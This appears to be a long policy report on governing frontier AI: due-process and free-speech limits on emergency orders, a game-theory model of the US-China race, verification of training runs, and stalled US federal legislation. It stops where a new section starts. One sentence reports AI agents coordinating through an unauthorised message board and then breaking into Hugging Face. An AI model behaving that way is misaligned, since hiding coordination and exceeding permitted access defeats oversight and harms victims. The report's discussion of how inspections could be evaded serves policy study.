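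Due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, can allow the government to act before a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize and destroy spoiled food without a prior hearing because the owner could sue afterwards. The FRONTIER Act is more vulnerable to a due process challenge where it delays that later review. It lets courts hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional, but it is less clear whether a developer could argue during the first 45 days that a particular order violated its rights.

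A developer might also argue that blocking a model violates its right to free speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and an order against publishing a model's weights looks something like a ban on publishing a book. The government would answer that it is restricting what the model can do rather than the expression of an opinion, and that people can't read weights the way they read code. Courts could rule for either side, and the government would have a better chance of defending a short, narrow order than a permanent ban.

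### Users, copies and competitors

Hospitals, programmers and small businesses may depend on the model by the time an emergency order arrives. Suppose Northfield's customers would lose $5 million a day without it. A 41-day suspension would cost them $205 million. That would be worthwhile if the suspension removed a 0.3% chance of a $100 billion disaster. For a $1 billion disaster, the bill's threshold, the suspension would have to remove a more than 20% chance. The bill does not require the Secretary to make this comparison.

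It does allow narrow orders, which can apply to particular users, purposes or means of access. Anthropic's experience in June shows that a narrow order can still shut out everybody if the company cannot tell its users apart. A law could reduce this problem by requiring developers to build selective controls in advance, as well as the means of complete shutdown that Lieu and Moran want.

No order can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act's orders bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but not unrelated people who have the weights. An order could still stop the developer from releasing updates. For open-weight models, though, the last effective time to intervene is before publication, which is the strongest argument for pre-deployment approval. A legislature could require approval only for publishing the weights of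 the most capable models, and let developers release without approval any model they can later withdraw.

Smaller companies would rightly object that this favours rivals that do not release their weights. Requiring approval generally favours large companies, which can afford the lawyers and the wait. Emergency orders favour them less, since they cost a developer nothing until it receives one, but the fixed daily fine is again hardest on small companies. Congress could instead tie the fine to revenue, as Anthropic proposed for civil penalties in June.

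## What would an international regime need?

An American emergency order could take an American company's model offline, but it would not stop a developer in China from releasing an equally dangerous one. Anyone can download published model weights, and an AI agent can attack computers in any country. Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

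Governments also hesitate to restrain their own companies because they fear that a rival will not do the same. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and that he would not "stifle growth", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). A simple game helps show when this fear makes sense and what would overcome it.

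### The race as a game

Suppose countries A and B can each restrain their developers or let them race. If only one races, it gains a lead worth 6 (in arbitrary units) and the other loses 10, because falling behind hurts more than being ahead helps. Each country that races also adds to the risk of a disaster, and this added risk harms both countries equally. The table shows the results when this harm is small (2) or large (8).

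| Outcome | Each racer adds a danger of 2 | Each racer adds a danger of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |
| A races, B restrains | A 4, B −12 | A −2, B −18 |
| Both race | A −4, B −4 | A −16, B −16 |

When the danger is small, country A does better by racing, whatever country B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A loses 4 by racing and 12 by holding back. B is in the same position, so both race and each loses 4, although neither would have lost anything if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone will not solve it because each country gains by breaking its word.

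When the danger is large, a country that races alone does worse than it would under mutual restraint, so neither wants to race if it expects the other to hold back. But if A expects B to race, A will race too, because racing would then give it −16 and holding back −18. Game theorists call this an assurance game. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to hold back too. The two countries mainly need reliable information about each other, and penalties matter less.

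The game is a prisoner's dilemma if each country that races adds a danger below 6, and an assurance game if it adds between 6 and 10. Above 10, neither country would race even if the other did. A dispute about how dangerous AI is can therefore also be about which game the countries are playing.

American officials mostly talk as if the danger from AI matters much less than keeping their lead over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Security Council that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly. If the American and Chinese governments both believed him, they might want restraint out of self-interest.

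Both governments would have to believe the same assessment of the danger. If country A thinks the danger is small and country B thinks it is large, A will race regardless, and B, expecting this, will race too. Because the less worried country's view determines whether both race, there is good reason to produce scientific evidence that the two governments trust equally.

Real governments also have less control than this model assumes, because companies race against rivals in their own country. OpenAI's Sam Altman denied at the UN that his company was "locked in a race", but ABC News noted that both his and Amodei's companies had released new models in the week since the two men first called for a slower pace.

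### When cheating does not pay

In a prisoner's dilemma, a pact holds only if it makes cheating unprofitable:

gain from cheating < chance of detection × penalty

In the small-danger case, A gains 4 by racing while B keeps its promise. If other countries can impose a penalty of 10, perhaps by cutting off A's supply of chips and raising tariffs, the chance of detection has to be above 40% to deter A. If the penalty is only 5, the chance has to be above 80%. A penalty below 4 will not deter A even if inspectors are certain to catch the violation.

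The chance of detection depends partly on how long cheating takes. If inspectors have a 15% chance each month of discovering a secret training run, they have a 62% chance of catching one that lasts six months. The expected penalty is then 6.2, which is enough to deter it. A two-month run has a 28% chance of detection and an expected penalty of 2.8, so it would be worth the risk. Faster chips or better algorithms could therefore undermine a pact by shortening training runs, even if the inspections stayed the same.

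The threat of a penalty also has to be believable. Cutting off trade hurts the country that does it, and a cheater with a large enough lead might no longer care. Chatham House, a London think tank, says China and the United States are competing for a strategic advantage that rivals could not match. If the advantage is that large, no realistic penalty outweighs it, and the pact can work only if inspectors find a forbidden training run early enough for someone to stop it.

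### Four models for an AI agreement

Governments already cooperate on other dangerous technologies and industries, in ways that differ in who does the checking and what happens to a cheat.

| Model | How it works now | What it would do for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Countries declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks it with visits, seals and cameras | International inspectors would check data centres for forbidden training runs |
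| Civil aviation | A UN agency sets standards, each country certifies its own aircraft and airlines, and others can turn away airlines from badly supervised countries | Each country would certify its own developers, and others could keep uncertified models off their markets |
| Bank supervision | The Basel Committee of regulators agrees minimum standards, which its members are expected to write into national law | Regulators would agree on common tests, definitions of incidents and levels of security |
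| Suppliers' club | Countries that make a scarce input agree on who may buy it, as exporters of nuclear technology do | Countries that make advanced chips would sell them only to buyers that accept safety rules |

Nuclear safeguards are the most demanding of these and the most often proposed. Chips resemble enriched uranium in being scarce, physical and countable. But nearly all uses of AI chips are lawful, and a training run produces a file that anyone who has it can easily copy. The IAEA also cannot punish anyone. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto, so an AI agency built the same way could not easily act against the two countries that matter most.

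The aviation model relies on access to markets, so it can work without the Security Council. If an airline wants to land in New York, its government has a reason to supervise it properly. A developer that wanted to sell in Europe, India and Japan would have a similar reason to get certified. This would work fairly well for models that companies sell as a service, but much less well for downloadable weights or for models used only inside the company.

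The Basel approach would be the easiest to start because it needs no treaty, but it is also easy to ignore. The Basel Committee agreed on its second set of capital standards in 2004, and the United States had still not fully applied them when the financial crisis struck in 2008.

A suppliers' club has a built-in penalty, because a country that breaks the rules loses access to new chips. The club could be small, since a few companies dominate the supply chain: Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies TSMC's most advanced machines. The difficulty is that China would be outside the club and would call it a cartel.

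### American chip controls

The United States already restricts China's access to chips, but it does so to protect its lead rather than offering access as a reward for safe behaviour. In November, Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy, with a licence, was still the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new curbs as one of several tests of the two countries' improved relations.

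A safety agreement would need chip export controls that the United States could ease if China accepted inspections. If China cannot buy the best chips whatever it does, it has no reason to accept inspections to get them. Easing the controls, however, would strengthen a rival. Supporters of the present policy can reply that a longer American lead lets American companies be more cautious, but this depends on the companies using the lead that way, which no federal rule requires.

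Bessent also said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind". If he is right, the United States and its allies will keep their leverage for some time. But every restriction gives China another reason to end its dependence on foreign chips, so a club that wanted to trade chips for safety rules would do better to make the offer soon.

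### What inspectors could see

Large training runs are hard to hide completely. A run of 10^26 operations, the American legal threshold, would occupy about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The chips, their cooling and other equipment would draw about 45 megawatts, nearly as much as 40,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph a building large enough to hold them and its cooling plant, and the electricity company knows how much power the building uses.

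Neither can show what the chips are doing. A data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one running a model to answer customers' questions, and a government could spread the training run over ten smaller sites. Smaller runs are even harder to find. The distilled model described earlier, which took 1.8 × 10^24 operations to train, would need fewer than 600 of the same chips for 90 days and less than one megawatt of power. Inspectors would also be very unlikely to find a better algorithm or a copy of a model's weights on a hard drive.

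To learn more, inspectors need access to the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a commentary, would have operators declare what their chips are doing and would allow limits on how fast the chips exchange data. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to share results constantly, while answering a user takes only a few. A data centre with slow connections between chips could therefore keep running existing services such as ChatGPT but would train large models poorly.

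Reinforcement learning is a problem for the treaty's limits on training. Developers now get much of their progress from it, and a model that learns this way spends much of its training producing answers, which looks a lot like ordinary use. The limits would therefore hinder the huge pre-training runs of a few years ago more than the newer methods.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification, so that a regime would not rely on any single method. The layers include security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. If each layer had a 30% chance of exposing a violation and the layers were independent, the six together would have an 88% chance. In practice they would not be fully independent, since a government that could tamper with the devices could probably also intimidate the staff. Much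 of the equipment still has to be built and tested against a determined state.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the most optimistic assessment. It concludes that verifying many kinds of agreement is probably feasible even at short notice, given substantial political will and some participation by the countries under inspection. But it also says that some of the work has to start early, such as tracking existing chips and building data centres that both sides trust.

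The second condition may be harder to meet. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. American companies also keep these secret, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence even under a voluntary arrangement. A device that reported only how much computation a data centre had used for training would reveal far less, so negotiators are more likely to agree on limits to the size of training runs than on inspections of the models.

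### Red lines, the UN and China

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts, assesses the evidence but does not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to discuss it. Neither can bind a country or a company, but the panel could supply the shared evidence that an assurance game needs. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the panel has already described how OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board before they broke into Hugging Face in July.

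A month after the two bodies were created on paper, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI scientists, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI to forbid everywhere. By early December 2026 governments had not done so, though they were talking about AI more. At the General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned it. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it.

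On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei asked governments to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify one another's commitments and common standards for testing models. Altman asked for common measures of capability and risk and for fast incident reporting. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the victim in July, proposed requiring developers to share full records of what their agents do. He was also more worried than the others about a few companies or countries controlling the technology.

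ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband agreed with the executives that the world could not leave the problem to them. The United States opposed a global regime, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

China says it wants the UN to make global rules for AI. A foreign ministry spokesperson repeated in September that the UN should be the "main channel", according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). In 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, likely to be based in Shanghai. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against exclusive technological blocs and urged countries to promote open-source models.

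These positions appeal to countries that build no frontier models and fear dependence on American companies. They also suit China, which has a veto in the Security Council and produces the best downloadable models. The emphasis on open models fits badly with strict safety rules, since nobody can recall published weights.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and China have made more progress with each other than at the UN. In September they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), matches the American one on both points. Before a November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the talks would also cover sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

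Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said publicly which incidents would lead Washington or Beijing to use the channel. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington would have to decide whether to admit it before Beijing found out. A written list of events that require a call would make that decision easier. Regular contact has some value even without a list. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency arises.

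In November, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said this meant neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement. The agreement he described has no inspections or penalties. It may hold anyway, because few leaders want a machine to start a war for them, and a country gives up little by keeping a human in charge.

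### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes both China and the United States, in 2027. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed using the year to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, built on what the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
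- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third guardrails could become enforceable duties, since California, Illinois and the EU have already put parts of them into law. The first is much harder, because a country could sign it sincerely and still not know how to comply. Britain's own AI Security Institute has advised that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December,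 which may give the compact more substance.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants the international agreement before a dedicated British law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger rules at home. This makes some sense because few frontier developers are based in Britain, so a British law would do little about the global danger and might lead companies to move research elsewhere.

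The drawback is that Britain will be asking other countries to accept duties that it has not imposed on its own companies. The G20 works by consensus, and one of its most powerful members rejects global rules, so agreement could take a long time. Some of the compact would be useful even if no other country joined. Burnham's government is already bringing in a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious cyberattacks on essential services. Without waiting for the United States or China, it could also require AI developers to report dangerous incidents.

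### The case against a treaty, and narrower agreements

Chatham House considers cooperation on AI "near impossible" under present conditions. The United States has most of the leading companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little by letting other countries have a say. UN bodies cannot override a powerful government, and seeking consensus tends to weaken their agreements. They are also slow, so a treaty that took five years to negotiate could cover a kind of training that developers had already abandoned.

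Regulatory capture is another risk, because regulators have far less money and expertise than the companies. According to Chatham House, Britain's £100 million for its AI institute over two years was less than large laboratories spend in a week. International regulators would depend on developers for technical advice, and developers might recommend rules that only established companies can meet. Bank regulators have also relied on the companies they supervise. The 2004 Basel standards let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed, and many turned out to have too little.

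The sceptics are right about a comprehensive treaty, at least while the American government opposes one. Their argument is weaker against small agreements on matters that each side can check for itself. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on the inspections needed to detect underground nuclear tests, so they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. An AI equivalent would be a duty to announce very large training runs, because other countries could compare the announcements with what they knew about chips and electricity.

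By this standard, Amodei's ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would be hard to enforce, even if countries readily signed it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids such weapons however a country develops them, but it has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years after joining. A new ban would be more useful if it also required each government to make its developers test whether their models can help develop biological weapons, and block that ability. Governments could check compliance by testing any publicly available model, whichever country it came from.

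Narrow agreements would do little to change the race, since announcing a training run does not limit its size. Chatham House suspects that durable rules may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing is plainly harder to defend politically. If so, preparation still matters, because tracking chips and testing monitoring devices takes years. Governments that waited for the crisis could sign a treaty quickly but would have no way to verify compliance.

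## Why does the United States still have no binding federal law?

Most leading developers are American, so an international duty to announce large training runs would have little effect unless US law required those companies to comply. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law setting safety duties for frontier developers. Presidents and legislators have tried several times since 2025 to set a national AI policy, and the early attempts aimed mainly to eliminate state rules.

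### Blocking state laws first

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Overriding state law with federal law is called preemption, and Congress usually does it to replace many state rules with one national rule. This moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing", as Bullock (2026) puts it in *Congress Should Do Something*.

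On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. Republican leaders had used a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority, so they did not need Democratic votes, but they could not unite their own party. Several Republican governors objected, as did Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who did not want to lose state protections before Congress had passed its own.

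President Trump and his allies tried again that autumn by asking Congress to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Republican leaders dropped the idea in December. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it controversial and thought "both sides are kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gives three reasons for opposing state laws: fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; some states may force models to give false answers in the name of preventing discrimination; and some state laws reach beyond the state's borders and interfere with interstate commerce. The order reflects a belief that the United States is in a race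 for AI supremacy and will lose if regulation slows its companies down.

The order relied on lawsuits, money and federal agencies because a president cannot cancel a state law by declaring a policy against it. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and states with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband funding. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. California's S.B. 53 still took effect three weeks after the order. *Oversight by Invitation*, an analysis from the law firm Jones Walker (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026), describes state law as still the most binding instrument in force in June 2026.

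The order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and asked two White House advisers to recommend legislation. Their recommendations, published on 20 March 2026, ran to four pages and left oversight to existing agencies, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). The advisers also warned Congress against vague standards and open-ended liability (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

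Those are fair warnings, since a company can hardly obey a duty it does not understand. But the recommendations were not binding. Someone still had to write a bill that could pass, and Republicans did not agree on one. Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* describes Blackburn's own sweeping bill as an alternative approach.

### Ninety days, then thirty

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the administration took the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks more seriously. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May that would have asked developers to give the government up to 90 days' access to certain frontier models before release. He cancelled the signing a few hours beforehand. The next morning, according to Loring and colleagues, he said such an order "gets in the way" of staying ahead of China.

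On 2 June he signed a version with a limit of 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under the White House's final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency (NSA) tests models' cyber abilities against a classified benchmark to decide which ones the order covers. Developers can then choose whether to share those models. The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

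The 30-day period comes before a developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", a term the order does not define, so the developer has a lot of control over when the period starts. Loring and colleagues argue that the scheme resembles oversight but includes no power to block a release. They also read the cut from 90 days to 30 as a sign that officials saw the review as harmful to competitiveness rather than as useful safety work.

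The administration had reasonable grounds for a voluntary scheme. The order gave agencies 60 days to design one, while a statute might take years, and the NSA knows more about cyberattacks than almost any private evaluator. Developers would also lose less of their lead under a shorter review. Within hours, Anthropic called the order "an important step". But the developers most likely to volunteer already test their models carefully, and the order does nothing about a developer that refuses.

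### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They argued that the president's order was insufficient and that lasting rules had to come from Congress, according to the law firm Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Obernolte had supported the moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos led her to support the bill.

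The draft would have made large frontier developers publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed outside auditors. It would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and the authority to write detailed rules. In return, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

Almost nobody was satisfied with the bill. Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, calls it a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". The House Democrats' commission on AI did not support it. According to Akin, House majority leader Steve Scalise thought it might not protect innovation enough and wanted broader preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it. The advocacy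 group ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The two sponsors were relatively junior and did not appear to have their leaders' support, so they had little protection from this opposition.

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept the June draft's provisions on frontier models and dropped most of the rest. The bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the size of the developer. The bill also included emergency powers and narrower preemption than the draft. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, who had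 raised concerns about the June draft, called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, called the situation "a four-alarm fire." He considered the bill imperfect but wanted something that could pass this Congress. He pushed for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley. The bill was still in a House committee that month.

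### One national rule, or a minimum that states can exceed

The moratorium and the defence bill proposal failed because they would have preempted state laws, and preemption did much to turn people against the June draft. It is also what companies most want from a federal law. If every state can add its own requirements, a developer that serves the whole country has to follow the strictest of them, and voters in Ohio may end up with rules that only Californians chose. Obernolte and Trahan add that AI risks cross state lines, so people's protection should not depend on where they live.

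Safety groups want federal law to set a floor that states may exceed. In their September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and its allies also asked Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Brad Carson, ARI's president, called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He argued that it would turn the existing floor into a ceiling that states could not exceed, however dangerous the technology became.

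A narrow ceiling is a possible compromise. Congress would override state laws on catastrophic risk, where it had written its own rules, and leave other state laws alone. The table compares the three versions.

| | Federal floor | Narrow ceiling | June draft's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Stay in force | Federal rules replace them | Federal rules replace them |
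| A stricter state law on catastrophic risk, passed in 2027 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked for three years if it regulates development |
| Texas's ban on developing AI that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct | Stays in force | Stays in force | Almost certainly blocked |
| What a frontier developer must follow | Federal rules and any stricter state ones | One set of rules on catastrophic risk | One set of rules on developing models |

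Trahan's office said the June draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws, along with California's rule on disclosing training data and part of its rule on watermarks. Bullock expects courts to read the draft much more broadly. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a case about federal meat inspection, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork. Although the ban applied to sales, it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state rule about chatbots on sale might count as a rule about development if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Many of the states' child safety laws could be blocked on that basis.

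An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the type of preemption can matter. Suppose a federal law would add 7 units of protection to what existing state frontier laws provide, there is a 30% chance that a state will pass a stricter law worth 10 units in the next three years, and the broad ceiling would remove other state protections worth 2 units.

- Floor: the federal law is worth 7.
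- Narrow ceiling: it is worth 7 − (0.3 × 10) = 4.
- Broad ceiling: it is worth 7 − (0.3 × 10) − 2 = 2.

If the chance of a stricter state law is 80%, the floor is still worth 7, but the narrow ceiling is worth −1 and the broad one −3. People who agree on everything else in the bill may therefore disagree about a ceiling, since someone should accept one only if they expect little more from the states. These figures exclude the cost of complying with many laws, which is the companies' main complaint.

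For now, the patchwork argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because the three state laws are nearly identical. It would become stronger if California adopted the mandatory standards and shutdown power it proposed on 18 November. Safety groups would then also lose more from preemption, so both sides now have more reason to refuse a compromise.

Bullock would accept a narrow ceiling in exchange for a strong federal law, and thinks most of the AI safety community would at least not oppose one. The federal government can do some things better than states can. For example, xAI complies with S.B. 53 by publishing a cursory description of its practices, and California has no realistic way to demand more. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set a "minimum quality" for such documents. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of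 AI safety concerns, so states could lose their laws and get weak federal enforcement in return.

### The Senate talks

In September, Senators Thune, Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) and Ted Cruz (the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee) negotiated a bill that would have gone further than the House bills in some respects. Developers would have had a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could have challenged those decisions in federal court. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relayed a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The senators had not published any text.

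A power to block releases would be a much bigger federal concession than the disclosure rules in the June draft, and a safety group might accept a ceiling in exchange for it. The value of that trade would depend on how much power the government got, which the negotiators had not settled. They also disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

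On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By the next day, there was public disagreement about how far it should go. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's lead Democrat, had raised concerns on X.

The talks stalled before the end of the month. Cruz said he was frustrated and that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections.

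House leaders were in no hurry to legislate either. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the September recess until the House passed AI safeguards. On 29 September, Johnson appeared at the White House with Trump and the AI executives who had come to sign their voluntary commitment. He promised "steady hands" but did not promise legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

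### Two approaches in November

After the elections, the House sponsors moved further apart on how strict a federal law should be. On 19 November Trahan released revisions to the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues noted that the revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards.

The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would set binding standards, require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and create a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models.

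The sponsors side with the safety groups on preemption. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy likes that it would leave room for her state, Utah, to set safeguards. Her support shows that a floor can appeal to Republicans who care about states' rights, as it did in the fight over the moratorium.

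But the proposal is only an outline, and Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts and the relevant committees for advice on the text of a bill. Companies have also not had to decide how hard to fight a federal law that would give them new duties without the single national rule they want.

### Committees, 60 votes and a veto

Even a popular bill can fail at several points in Congress. It normally starts in a committee, whose chair decides whether to hold a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on it. Senator Josh Hawley's bill to require federal testing of advanced AI, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that didn't comply, went to Cruz's committee in September 2025. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* still listed that referral as the latest action. Cruz also cancelled a markup on AI before the August recess,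 saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

The broader a bill is, the more committees can claim jurisdiction over it. The June draft covered jobs, education, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models. It would also have renewed a law on sharing information about cyber threats, and that renewal was already stalled, partly because of political objections to the agency involved. The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this difficulty by covering less, but its sponsors have fewer benefits to offer members who do not care much about catastrophic risk.

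In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can block one. The budget procedure used for the moratorium avoids this requirement, but only for provisions that mainly concern federal spending or taxes. In 2025 Cruz tied the moratorium to broadband funding so that it would qualify. It would be very hard to do the same for a duty to test AI models.

The president can then veto the bill. Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Trump would probably veto a licensing law, since his June order explicitly ruled one out. He might accept disclosure rules, because his December order called for a national standard and directed officials to consider one for disclosure. But that order also required the national framework to forbid conflicting state laws, so he would probably sign a bill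 only if it preempted those laws.

### What changes in January

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when all its unfinished bills expire and their sponsors have to introduce them again. Congress could still act in December, but the Senate negotiators would have to settle their differences within weeks. A bill passed near the end of the session would also be vulnerable to a pocket veto. The president normally has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill or send it back. If Congress has adjourned by then and he does nothing, the bill dies and Congress cannot override him.

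Democrats won both chambers in November, so they will decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee, and Scalise will no longer set the House's schedule. Sponsors of a federal floor should find it much easier to get hearings and votes, given that the House Democrats' AI commission rejected the June draft. The new chairs can also call executives and officials to testify, which might settle some of the factual disputes about who is able to test a model.

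The Senate's 60-vote rule will remain unless a Democratic majority changes it, and Trump could still veto a bill. That majority may have to choose between a bill that limits how strict state laws can be, which he would sign, and one that sets a minimum standard states can exceed, which he would probably veto. Delay is a bigger problem for companies that want a single national rule than for Democrats who want a federal minimum, because state laws stay in force in the meantime and more are on the way.

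## If voters want regulation, why do legislators hold back?

Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI well before the November elections, yet Congress set no safety duties for frontier developers. The industry's money is only part of the explanation. The companies disagreed with one another in 2026, much of their campaign spending failed, and most people who wanted regulation based their votes on other issues.

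### What voters want

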